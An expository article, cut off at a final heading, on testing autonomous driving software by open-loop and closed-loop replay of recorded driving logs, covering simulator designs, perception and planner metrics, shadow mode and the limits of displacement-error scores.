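# Open-loop and closed-loop replay of driving logs for testing autonomous driving software

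## What a driving log records and the two ways to run software against it

Log replay tests self-driving software on recordings of real drives instead of on the road. As a car drives through ordinary traffic, its computers store a driving log, which records what the cameras and other sensors measure, what the software works out from those measurements, and what the car then does. Engineers later run a new version of the software on a computer in an office or data centre and feed it the log, so that it receives the data it would have received in the car.

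Developers replay driving logs because road tests are slow and never repeat exactly. In *Reactive-Replay Approach for Verification and Validation of Closed-Loop Control Systems*, Bach, Holzäpfel and colleagues (2017) found that road tests with prototype hardware are hard to reproduce, and that collecting a large, balanced sample is expensive. They reused recorded driving data in simulation to develop a predictive cruise control, and reported that this substantially reduced early road mileage.

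The two replay modes differ in what happens when the new software makes a decision other than the recorded one. In open-loop replay, the recording continues unchanged. In closed-loop replay, the software's output moves a simulated car, and a simulator recomputes some or all of the scene to match. Engineers call the car under test the ego.

### The parts of a driving system

The traditional design is a pipeline, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as four separate subsystems: perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns raw sensor output (camera images, radar returns, and point clouds from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. Localisation runs alongside perception and works out where the ego is on a map. Prediction estimates where each object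 will be over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory, a series of future positions with a time for each, and the controller converts it into steering, accelerator and brake commands.

Companies divide the software into modules differently. *How autonomous vehicle simulation works*, an online essay that designs a simulator for an imaginary developer, uses a single "behavior" module to reason about what other road users might do and to choose the trajectory. In most pipelines, though, the modules exchange messages in a fixed format. Perception publishes a message with the positions of nearby road users, and the planner subscribes to it. Any program can send that message as long as the format is right. Replay depends on this, since a file on a disk can supply the messages as well as a live camera can.

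The alternative to the pipeline is an end-to-end policy, a single learned model that turns sensor data into a planned path or controls. This avoids brittle interfaces between stages. In a pipeline, engineers may tune perception to score well on a measure of object detection that has little to do with driving well, and a planner that receives only an object list lacks any information the list omits. Guan and colleagues stress that the term "end-to-end" now includes systems with internal structure. Many recent systems still produce object lists or maps of occupied space on the way to a plan, but count as end-to-end because developers train all the stages together for the final driving task.

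An engineer can substitute recorded data at several points in a pipeline, but only at the sensor input and the plan output of a pure end-to-end policy. Once the car has left its recorded path, a simulator needs to generate only a new object list to test a pipeline's planner, whereas testing an end-to-end policy requires new camera images.

### What a log stores at each boundary

A log is a time-stamped record of the data that crosses these boundaries. Between the sensors and perception, it records images, lidar points, radar returns, and readings from satellite positioning and motion sensors. Between perception and the planner, it records object lists, traffic-light states, and the ego's estimated pose (its position and heading). After the planner, it records the planned trajectory and the commands to the vehicle. The log also records the car's measured motion, which can differ a good deal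 from the plan. When a safety driver takes over (a disengagement), the car stops following the software's plan, and the log contains both the plan and the car's actual path.

Not every log has every layer, mostly because sensor data is so large. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a public dataset and test framework from Motional with 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The full sensor recordings exceed 200 terabytes, or over 150 gigabytes per hour, and Motional released sensor data for only 128 hours. For the rest, users get the positions and movements of objects, traffic-light states and a map.

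These logs also differ from the ones a robotaxi company collects from its own software. People drove the nuPlan cars by hand, because a planner trained on partly automated driving may learn the automation's flaws. Karnchanachari and colleagues generated the object lists afterwards with an offline system that uses later frames as well as earlier ones, and they inferred the state of the traffic lights from whether cars at the junction were moving or waiting. The object lists are therefore cleaner than a car could compute while driving. To measure the effect, the researchers added noise to the objects' sizes and poses, scaled to the gap between offline and on-board detection. The score of a learned planner, UrbanDriver, fell from 0.67 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop is small, but the test covered only one planner and one kind of error.

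Running new software on a log requires deciding which recorded messages to keep and which to discard. For a new localisation module, the steps in Autoware's *an example procedure for adding and evaluating a new node* are to start the system with planning and control switched off, play the recording, and redirect the recorded localisation messages so that the new module's messages replace them. Without the redirection, the modules downstream would receive both sets of messages.

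The point where recorded data enters the software determines which parts the test covers. Autoware, an open-source driving system, has one tool that plays back sensor recordings to test sensing, perception and localisation, and another that simulates the output of perception and localisation to test planning and control alone. Logs can also be used to test individual processes. *Process replay*, a regression test for the driver-assistance software openpilot, runs a segment (a short stretch of a log) through one process at a time and compares the output with that of an earlier run known to be good.

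### The two modes defined

At time step $t$, $x_t$ is the ego's position, heading and speed, $o_t$ is the data the software receives, and $u_t$ is the software's output. On a real road these form a loop, in which $o_t$ leads to $u_t$, $u_t$ moves the ego to $x_{t+1}$, and the ego's new position affects the next data $o_{t+1}$.

Open-loop replay takes every $x_t$ and every $o_t$ from the log. The software still computes $u_t$, and the test program stores it, but $u_t$ has no effect on anything the software receives later. Applied Intuition (2022), a company that sells simulation tools to vehicle developers, says that open-loop replay has no model of the vehicle's dynamics and that the ego stays fixed to its position in the original file.

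Closed-loop replay takes the starting state $x_0$ from the log and then computes the rest. A vehicle model $f$ gives $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, and the software next receives data that depend, at least in part, on the simulated $x_{t+1}$. Many engineers call this re-simulation. (Applied Intuition uses "re-simulation" for both modes, which is a common source of confusion.)

Open-loop replay removes only the feedback from the software's output to the car's motion. The software's modules still affect one another. If a new detector misses a cyclist, the planner plans without the cyclist, and the stored output shows it. But the plan does not move the car, so the ego vehicle gets exactly as far along its route as the recorded car did. Open-loop replay therefore can't show whether a planner trades progress for safety or the reverse. For this reason, *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway work zones,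 adds closed-loop runs in the simulator CARLA.

Closed-loop replay lets the simulated ego depart from the recorded one in position, heading or timing, a gap called pose divergence. Differences in timing are easy to overlook. *How autonomous vehicle simulation works* describes a case from a lecture by Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo in which the simulated car drives more slowly than the real one did. Another driver had waited for the real car to pass and then pulled out. In the simulation, that driver pulls out at the recorded moment and the two cars collide. Applied Intuition warns that a closed-loop run can become inaccurate once the simulated behaviour departs too far from the log. How far it can depart before that happens depends on what the simulator recomputes.

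### Three feedback paths

"Closing the loop" bundles together three separate effects of the ego's decisions, and a simulator can include some and leave out others.

In closed-loop replay, by definition, the software under test controls the ego's motion, and simulating that motion takes some modelling. A planner in nuPlan returns a list of future poses, and the format allows even a sideways jump. Karnchanachari and colleagues therefore pass the list through a controller, partly to keep contestants from cheating. A tracking algorithm works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the planned path, and a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as one front and one rear wheel rolling without slip, moves the ego accordingly. The framework also allows perfect tracking, which places the ego on the planned path as if the car could follow it exactly.

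The sensor view is what the ego would see from its new position. It is easy to compute if the log holds object lists. Each object has a position on the map, so the simulator can recalculate where it lies relative to the simulated ego. Applied Intuition includes such a coordinate transformation in its closed-loop mode. Camera images and lidar points are harder to adapt because they were recorded from the real car's position. If the simulator plays them back unaltered, they do not match the simulated car's speed and position readings. The recorded view also has gaps that shifting coordinates cannot fill. For example, if the simulated car turns a corner earlier than the real one did, it enters a street that the recorded data do not yet show. Rendering new sensor data addresses both problems.

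The behaviour of other road users is the remaining path. In replayed traffic they repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego does, while in reactive traffic a model controls them. nuPlan's reactive cars start with their recorded position and speed, follow the centre line of their lane, and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that adjusts a car's acceleration based on its speed and its distance from the car in front. Pedestrians and cyclists stay on their recorded tracks even in this mode, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too uncooperative to model well, so the mode closes this path for vehicles only. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula with a learned model, and the ego and the vehicles around it all update ten times a second.

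Three paths, each open or closed, would give eight arrangements, but the four that keep the ego on its recorded trajectory all amount to plain open loop, because there is no new viewpoint to compute and no new behaviour for others to react to. Four more arrangements let the ego leave that trajectory. One of these, reactive traffic with unaltered camera images, makes little sense, since the images would show another car at its recorded position instead of where the traffic model has moved it. The other arrangements are all in use.

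| Arrangement | Ego's motion | What the software sees | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop (nuPlan's open-loop mode) | recorded | recorded | recorded |
| Closed loop on unaltered sensor data | simulated | recorded, apart from the ego's own speed and position | recorded |
| Closed loop, replayed traffic (nuPlan's non-reactive mode) | simulated | recomputed for the simulated position | recorded |
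| Closed loop, reactive traffic (nuPlan's reactive mode, *nuPlan-R*) | simulated | recomputed for the simulated position | modelled vehicles; nuPlan keeps pedestrians and cyclists recorded |

nuPlan gives a planner a separate score in each of its three modes, and the scores measure different things. In open loop the only criterion is how close the planned path lies to the one the human driver took. In both closed-loop modes the score combines collisions, staying on the drivable surface, progress, speed limits, comfort and a few other measures, none of which would mean much for a car that cannot leave its recorded path.

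### Why the same test goes by two names

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" do not neatly describe tests in which the ego drives freely among replayed traffic. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt fifteen Beijing intersections in CARLA and filled them with traffic movements taken from roadside cameras. The ego drives freely and the simulator renders new images for it at every step, while all other road users follow their recorded tracks. Yu and colleagues call this a simplified, "log-replay" form of closed-loop testing. They chose it because reactive models for so many vehicles would make large-scale testing impractical, and because they found existing models unstable at dense intersections.

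*MIXSIM*, by Suo, Wong and colleagues, uses the terms differently from nuPlan. It describes the industry's standard practice as "non-reactive open-loop replay", in which other road users do not react and the tested car cannot carry out its own actions. In one of the paper's baselines, however, the tested car does carry out its actions, braking or driving aggressively amid traffic that repeats the recording. By nuPlan's definitions, that baseline is closed-loop with non-reactive agents.

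The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines closed-loop testing as a virtual environment that takes the system's actions into account and in which simulated objects respond to those actions. Its example of open-loop testing is a system interacting with a recorded traffic situation. A test in which the ego moves freely through replayed traffic meets only part of the closed-loop definition and also matches the open-loop example. A developer who reports "closed-loop" results to a regulator would therefore do well to state which road users could react.

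"Open-loop" and "closed-loop" more commonly refer to whether the software under test controls the ego vehicle's motion. *CriticalScenes* (2026) defines closed-loop benchmarks as those in which the planner's predictions influence both the vehicle's motion and its later observations. This definition sets no requirement for how other traffic behaves, and nuPlan's labels follow the same usage.

### One braking manoeuvre in each arrangement

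For example, a recording might show the ego and a car behind it travelling in the same lane at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 20 m apart. The recorded ego keeps its speed throughout. Given the same scene, the new software brakes at 3 m/s² for 2 seconds and then holds 9 m/s.

In open loop, the software calls for braking at the first frame. At the next frame the ego is back on its recorded position, still doing 15 m/s, with the follower still 20 m behind, and the software calls for braking again. It may keep doing so well past the 2 seconds, because the ego never slows to the speed at which the software would stop braking. The stored plans show that the new software would brake where the recorded driver did not, and that each plan puts the ego 6 m behind its recorded position after 2 seconds. No collision can occur, because both cars are repeating a drive that had none. The run gives no evidence of whether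 braking was sensible or dangerous.

If the ego can now move, it covers 15 × 2 − ½ × 3 × 2² = 24 m in 2 seconds, while the recorded car covered 30 m, so the pose divergence is 6 m. It then grows by 6 m every second. The replayed follower is always 20 m behind where the recorded ego was, so it reaches the simulated ego when the divergence reaches 20 m. That happens when 6 + 6(t − 2) = 20, at about 4.3 seconds. The follower hits the ego at a relative speed of 6 m/s without braking, even though the car in front had been visibly slowing. Suo and colleagues give an example of the same failure, in which a replayed car runs into the back of the braking test car and a reactive one avoids it.

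The software's input before the impact depends on how the simulator produces sensor data. If the simulator recomputes object positions for the simulated ego, the software receives a gap to the follower that shrinks from 20 m to zero, and it could in principle speed up again. If the simulator plays back the original rear-camera images, the follower appears 20 m away up to and including the frame in which the simulator registers the crash.

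In the final case, the follower has a driver who reacts, braking 1 second after the ego does, equally hard and for equally long. The gap shrinks to 18.5 m after 1 second, 15.5 m after 2 and 14 m after 3, then stays there, with both cars at 9 m/s. The follower is now about 1.6 seconds behind the ego, up from 1.3 before the braking.

The final gap of 14 m depends on the assumed reaction delay. For a delay of τ seconds the gap is 20 − 6τ metres, so the cars touch only if the follower takes more than about 3.3 seconds to respond. The basic Intelligent Driver Model has no reaction delay, and a nuPlan follower would adjust at the next time step. This driver's actual delay can't be determined from the log, because the driver never had to brake during the recording.

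## What open-loop replay can test

In the braking example, open-loop replay stopped matching reality one time step after the software first called for the brakes. A real car would already have been moving more slowly, and its cameras would soon have recorded different images. An open-loop test is therefore valid only if the software would have received the same inputs if it had been driving the car.

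Let $o_t$ be the recorded input at step $t$, and $o'_t$ the input the new software would have received if it had been driving. The replay is valid up to step $t$ if $o_s = o'_s$ for every step $s \le t$. The two inputs are equal through step $t^*$, the first step at which the new software would have moved the car differently, because a decision can only change later inputs.

How much open-loop replay can test therefore depends mostly on when $t^*$ occurs. For a detector tested on its own, it never occurs, because the output goes to a scoring program and doesn't affect the car's path. An emergency braking system may run for thousands of kilometres before it would brake. For a planner, $t^*$ occurs almost immediately, because no planner reproduces a human's steering and speed exactly, so engineers have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

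The inputs can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to driving decisions. The news site Electrek reported that when Tesla made minor hardware changes in new cars, it ran some features, including automatic emergency braking, in the background while it checked the new equipment on real driving data. Recordings from the older hardware would not have matched exactly what the new cars measured. Timing matters too. Applied Intuition warns in *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021) that software on a slower computer than the car's can fall behind the recording and react late, with results that change from run to run. To prevent this, the company has a simulator control when each message arrives, so that the same inputs always produce the same result.

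### Perception and localisation against labels

Open-loop replay is best suited to testing perception. The camera images are the same whichever detector processes them, so an engineer can compare ten detectors on the same recorded drive.

In *Virtual Testing* (2020), the self-driving developer Aurora explains how it tests perception software, using the example of a bicyclist who passes very close to one of its cars. Specialists review the footage and label details such as the object's category (bicyclist) and speed (3 mph). Engineers then run a new version of the software on the raw sensor data and compare its output with the labels. Some of Aurora's tests measure general performance, such as how many pedestrians the software identifies correctly, while others check one ability, such as detecting that bicyclist right beside the car.

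Scoring requires a rule for deciding which detection belongs to which label. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors on two public datasets. Annotators of one dataset, nuScenes, labelled objects with 3D boxes twice a second. In each frame, the researchers' program pairs detections with labelled objects and accepts a pair only if the centres are within 2 metres. Unpaired labelled objects count as misses (false negatives), and unpaired detections count as phantoms (false positives).

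Precision is the share of detections that correspond to a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. For cars in nuScenes, BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.60. Precision and recall both depend on how confident the detector must be before a detection counts, so researchers usually vary this confidence threshold, plot precision against recall, and report the area under the curve as average precision.

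A car that the detector places 2.1 metres from its true position, just outside the matching limit, counts as both a missed object and a phantom, although Kaul and colleagues point out that a real planner could probably cope with the error.

Testing localisation requires no human labels of objects. The test compares the position and heading the software computes with a reference path, usually one that engineers calculate more precisely after the drive. Applied Intuition lists prediction with perception and localisation among the modules that teams usually test in open loop. The log shows where every road user went next, so forecasts can be checked against it. But some of those movements were responses to the recorded car. If a driver waited at a junction for that car to pass, a forecast that the driver would pull out counts as an error, even though it may be right for the drive the new software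 would have produced.

A test that has exposed a fault usually stays in use. Applied Intuition recommends writing a pass/fail rule for the test, running it on the current software to reproduce the fault, and adding it to a regression suite once a code change makes it pass. If the sensors or computers are not good enough to solve the problem, the test goes into a separate suite that tracks progress towards longer-term goals.

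All these scores cover only views from the recorded path. But a better detector might lead the planner to brake earlier, and the car would then pass the same pedestrians at different distances and speeds.

### False activations of functions that seldom act

Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent, rarely activates in ordinary driving and has no effect on the car until it does. An engineer can therefore test a new system by running it on sensor data recorded during human driving, without connecting it to the brakes. Until it first activates, it receives the same inputs it would have received on the road.

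If a new version activates five separate times in 50,000 km of uneventful driving, its false-activation rate is about one per 10,000 km, though with so few events the true rate could be quite different. Someone has to check each activation, because the human driver may have braked or swerved half a second later, which would make the activation justified. The engineers also have to decide how much braking counts. Kaul and colleagues cite a criterion from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, of a speed loss of roughly 3.5 m/s. The engineers have to calculate this loss, because the car in the recording never slowed down.

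After the first activation, the replay goes wrong as it did in the braking example. The recorded car continues at full speed, and the software may call for braking again in frame after frame. Forty such calls in two seconds are evidence of only one false activation. Testers usually count the first call, skip ahead in the log, and restart the software as if on a new drive.

The same limit applies to justified activations. Replaying a recording of a crash can show that the new version would have started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, but it takes a vehicle model to determine whether that would have prevented the crash. Failures to act are harder to count than false activations because counting them requires recordings of near-crashes, which are rare in ordinary driving.

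In October 2021 a Tesla software update exposed as many as 11,704 cars to false collision warnings or emergency braking, according to the US safety regulator's account in Collision Repair's *Invisible Hand*. Tesla sent out a fix two days later. Replay can catch such a fault before release if it comes from how the software interprets sensor data, but replay on office machines may well miss a fault in how the car's own computers start up or exchange messages.

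Drivers make similar complaints about adaptive cruise control, but open-loop replay is less suited to testing it. The regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 into unexpected braking under Tesla's cruise control, after driver reports had grown from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314. Cruise control sets the car's speed continuously, so the recording does not stay valid for long. A new version that follows the car ahead a little more closely soon reaches a position that is not in the log. Engineers can still replay logs and flag every sudden hard-braking request, but each request comes from a state that the new version might never have reached.

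### One plan against an expert driver

Open-loop replay can still test what a planner would do next at a given moment in a recorded scene. Aurora calls its version "manual driving evaluations". Trained vehicle operators drive the car while it records, and the company then compares the planner's intended trajectory with the one the operator took. For example, it can check whether the software would start a right turn sooner than the operator did. Aurora considers manually driven miles sometimes more valuable than autonomous ones because it can repeat the same test on every later software version.

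Each comparison between the planner and the expert is valid because the expert actually reached that state and the new planner did not affect the scene. The next comparison starts again from the expert's position. If the planner would have drifted 20 cm towards the kerb at each step, the test records a series of 20 cm errors but not the total drift of a metre or more. A planner that builds each plan on its previous one has a further problem, because its memory contains plans the car did not follow.

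A large difference between the planner's trajectory and the expert's is a reason to look at the case. But a planner can differ from an expert and still drive well, so a score based on displacement error can penalize good driving.

The limits of open-loop replay are clearest in disengagements. Applied Intuition describes a safety driver taking over and stopping a car that was approaching the end of a traffic jam at high speed. Open-loop replay shows why the driver stepped in and whether the perception software had detected the stationary cars. It can't show whether the takeover was necessary, because from then on the log contains only the driver's braking.

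### Shadow mode

New software can also run in shadow mode in a car on the road, receiving live sensor data and computing its decisions while a human or an older version of the software drives. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a driving mode that electronically disconnects every actuator interface but leaves the sensors and computers on, so the software can run without being able to steer or brake.

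In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla writes that it runs features in the background in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars and compares them with its existing driver assistance and with how people drive.

Shadow mode is open-loop testing on live data, and the same validity condition applies. It runs on the real hardware with real timing, on roads that no test fleet has visited. But an engineer can't run the same drive again with a corrected version unless the car saved the data, and nobody has labelled the scene. The car therefore needs rules for what to keep. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists several: two cameras give conflicting detections of an object, a detection flickers or disappears between frames, or the planner detects an obstacle ahead but doesn't try to avoid it. Such rules need no human labels,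 but they catch only failures that leave a visible inconsistency, so they would not flag a pedestrian that every camera missed.

Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, saw the appeal of using customers' cars to collect the hundreds of millions of kilometres that a statistical safety case needs. But the silent function's output "is not executed", which they call the open loop problem. They proposed starting a simulation from each recorded scene. Their method infers what each surrounding driver intended from later parts of the recording, and simulated drivers with those intentions then react to the function under test.

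Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO), which runs part of the simulation in the car itself. A virtual car drives alongside the real one and makes its own decisions from the real sensor data. Wang (2021), in *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*, addresses what happens when the two cars separate. The software converts object positions to the virtual car's viewpoint, but the surrounding traffic still responds only to the real car. Wang therefore limits each virtual car's lifetime and uses a "birth cycle" to govern when new ones start, so that the gap to reality doesn't grow indefinitely. Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, added triggers based on a measure of how critical a situation is and tried them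 on two simulated cases and one real one. These cases illustrate the method but are far too few to estimate how often it would miss a dangerous decision.

### Whether perception scores predict driving

Perception satisfies the validity condition, so open-loop replay can score it accurately, but whether a better score means better driving has to be tested. Ordinary detection metrics count every error equally. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) points out that missing a nearby pedestrian who is stepping into the road therefore lowers the score no more than missing an object far away.

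Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed to score a detector by how much its errors change a plan. They trained a neural network to predict where a car will be over the next 4 seconds, given a map and the objects around it. The network runs twice on each scene, once with the labelled objects $o^*$ and once with the detector's output $A(s)$ for the sensor data $s$, and the score adds up the differences between the two forecasts:

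$$\text{PKL}(A) = \sum_{0 < \Delta \le T} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*) \,\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\big)$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability of each possible position $x$, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. As a simplified example, suppose the forecast made with the correct objects gives 90% to driving on and 10% to stopping. If a phantom directly ahead reverses those figures, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If a phantom behind the car shifts the forecast only to 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002. Average precision would penalize the two phantoms about equally.

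Philion and colleagues found that PKL penalised missed objects more when they were close or fast, although nobody had programmed it to. They then asked paid online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous, choosing pairs on which PKL and the nuScenes Detection Score disagreed. The nuScenes Detection Score gives half its weight to average precision and half to the accuracy of position, size, heading, speed and other attributes. In 730 responses over 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This is evidence about what looks dangerous to laypeople, and the researchers reported that some of the workers had misunderstood the task.

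PKL scores depend on a planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) warns that they may change drastically with a different one, and *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds that a trained planner has errors of its own. PKL also assumes that other road users don't react during the forecast and that the ego receives no new observations, so it has the same limits as other open-loop tests.

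Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, directly tested the link between detection metrics and driving performance. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. With each of the resulting 16 detectors, the same driving system drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. They then correlated the detection metrics with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

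| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between plans from labelled and detected objects | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Final distance between those plans | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The table gives absolute values. All the metrics were informative about driving, and they took about four minutes to compute, whereas driving one detector through the routes took three days. The planner-aware metrics did worse than plain average precision, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. This surprising result should lower confidence that a planner-aware score is automatically more relevant. It does not settle the case against PKL, which Schreier and colleagues did not test. Their planner-aware metrics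 measure only the distance between two planned paths.

The order of the rows deserves little weight because, with 16 data points, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every other figure in its column. Schreier and colleagues caution that a different planner might rely on other cues. Their result may also be too favorable to replay, because they computed each detector's offline scores on drives that the detector itself had produced, whereas ordinary open-loop replay uses a log of someone else's driving.

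Kaul and colleagues took another route and left out the planner entirely. For each phantom they calculate the braking needed to avoid hitting it,

$$a = \frac{(v_{ego} - v)^2}{2\,\big(R - (v_{ego} - v)\,t_{react}\big)}$$

where $v$ is the phantom's apparent speed, $R$ its distance and $t_{react}$ a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. A stationary phantom 60 metres ahead of a car doing 15 m/s requires 2.0 m/s², and one at 30 metres requires 4.4 m/s². For missed objects they use a similar calculation that allows for the object's own acceleration. Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below their thresholds for criticality.

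The effort scores can also reverse a ranking based on error counts. On nuScenes, a pipeline that pairs a detector with a tracker called AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and its total needless speed loss was about 50% higher. On the Argoverse 2 dataset, the AB3DMOT pipeline had the lower total needless speed loss.

Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding cases worth examining, but say the scores do not replace closed-loop testing. Their results support this caution. About 90% of the missed cars in nuScenes with critical scores were off the ego's path, because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes. The worst phantom accumulated a speed loss of 200 m/s, equivalent to full emergency braking for 20 seconds. A real car would have stopped within the first few seconds, but the car in the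 log kept driving, so every new frame added to the total.

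## Scoring a planner by its distance from the human driver's path

The simplest way to compare a planner's intended path with the one the recorded driver took is to measure the distance between them. If a plan lists $H$ future positions $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_H$, and the log gives the recorded positions $p_1, \dots, p_H$ for the same times, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point:

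$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \lVert \hat p_i - p_i \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_H - p_H \rVert$$

A test program averages these errors over many scenes. *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production vehicles, uses 5-second plans with 20 positions per second, so $H = 100$. Plans on nuScenes usually have six positions, half a second apart. If such a plan falls another 0.2 m behind the recorded car at each step, its FDE is 1.2 m and its ADE is 0.7 m.

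Papers on nuScenes often call the result "L2 error", but they don't all compute it the same way. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out that the code for two end-to-end policies, ST-P3 and VAD, follows a different protocol from that of a third, UniAD. VAD's "3 s" figure averages the errors at every point up to 3 seconds, while UniAD's is the error at 3 seconds alone. The plan in the example would score 0.7 m under one protocol and 1.2 m under the other.

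Displacement error became the standard open-loop score for planners because it is repeatable and easy to compute. It needs only a log and a few lines of code, with no simulator. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, add that the planner sees real images of real traffic, so simulator realism isn't a concern. The score also suits learned planners, because most learn by imitation. Training adjusts the model until its plans lie close to the recorded driver's, so displacement error measures almost the same quantity. Researchers still report it for new models. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for driving, reports ADE at 3 and 5 seconds.

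Papers seldom explain why a low displacement error should mean good driving. The argument requires that the recorded driver drove well, that a plan closer to the recorded path is better, and that a planner that is slightly off at each moment would still be only slightly off after driving for a while.

### One recorded path among several good ones

Recorded drivers mostly drive well, but they take only one path through each scene. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *WOD-E2E* that ADE compares a plan with a single future when several may be reasonable. Their dataset, from Waymo, holds 4,021 segments of rare situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling over ahead. One driver might slow down for the birds and another might steer around them. If the log contains one of these responses, a planner that chooses the other gets a large error.

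Xu and colleagues had expert labellers rate three different 5-second paths per scene from 0 to 10. Their Rater Feedback Score measures how well a planned path matches the paths that the labellers rated highly. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* lists a score of 8.13 for the human driver's own path on the validation scenes. That path has zero displacement error by definition, but a planner could still get a higher Rater Feedback Score.

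The recorded path also loses points in closed-loop tests. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran the human's path through nuPlan's simulator as if it were a planner's output. It scored 94 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 80 with reactive traffic. Some of the loss is due to the driver and some to nuPlan's controller, which sometimes drifts off the path it is supposed to follow.

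The logged path also may not come from a human driver. The WOD-E2E segments mix manual and autonomous driving, so on some of them a low error means that the planner's path is close to the path Waymo's software drove.

### Distance and danger

A plan's distance from the recorded path does not measure its safety, even when the recorded driver is excellent. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) illustrates this with a recorded drive at 100 km/h. A safe plan that stays in its lane at 70 km/h has an ADE of 18.75 m, about 21 times the 0.90 m of a plan that keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 m to the right, off the road.

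The larger figure is the speed difference multiplied by the average time ahead. The difference is 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, and the positions in a 4-second plan with one every half-second are on average 2.25 seconds ahead, which gives 8.33 × 2.25 = 18.75 m. This assumes the car is travelling at 70 km/h from the start of the plan. If it braked at a realistic 2 m/s² instead, the ADE would be about 6.4 m, still seven times the error of the swerve.

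A car has much more room to differ from the recording lengthwise than sideways. A slightly different speed can add up to many metres over a few seconds, while the edge of the road may be less than a metre away. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) reports the lengthwise and sideways errors separately, which would at least distinguish KE:SAI's two plans. But a sideways error of 0.9 m can be a harmless shift within a wide lane or put a wheel over the kerb, and the formula doesn't include the kerb's position.

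Li and colleagues tested an optional last step in UniAD that bends the planned path away from other road users. On nuScenes, it lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the share of paths that cross the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The average displacement error rose only from 0.66 m to 0.77 m. Someone reading only the usual two metrics, displacement and collisions, would see a minor trade-off and miss that planned paths crossed the road edge more than four times as often.

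The formula also scores each position separately, so it doesn't measure whether a car could physically drive from one to the next. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, tested an end-to-end policy, VaVAM, in closed loop on scenes reconstructed from nuScenes logs. The planned motion broke a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning at 44% of positions. Smoothing the middle of each plan while keeping its endpoint changed the ADE by 3 cm but raised the driving score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. The same smoothing made UniAD's ADE 3 cm worse but raised its driving score from 27.8 to 37.3. VaVAM's plans from runs that ended in a collision were closer to the human path than its plans from runs that finished the route, with a median distance of 1.2 m against 2.0 m.

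Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, had annotators look at 151 of Waymo's rare scenes and judge whether a planner's path added a danger that the expert's path did not have. A group of AI agents and human reviewers then checked the labels. Poutine had the lowest 5-second ADE of the three planners, 2.44 m, and added a danger in 65% of scenes. RAP had the highest, 2.62 m, and added one in 51%. This reversed order may be chance, since there were only three planners and their ADEs differed by at most 18 cm. The rates are more informative, since every planner had an average error of around 2.5 m and added a danger in at least half the scenes.

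### Scoring well without looking at the road

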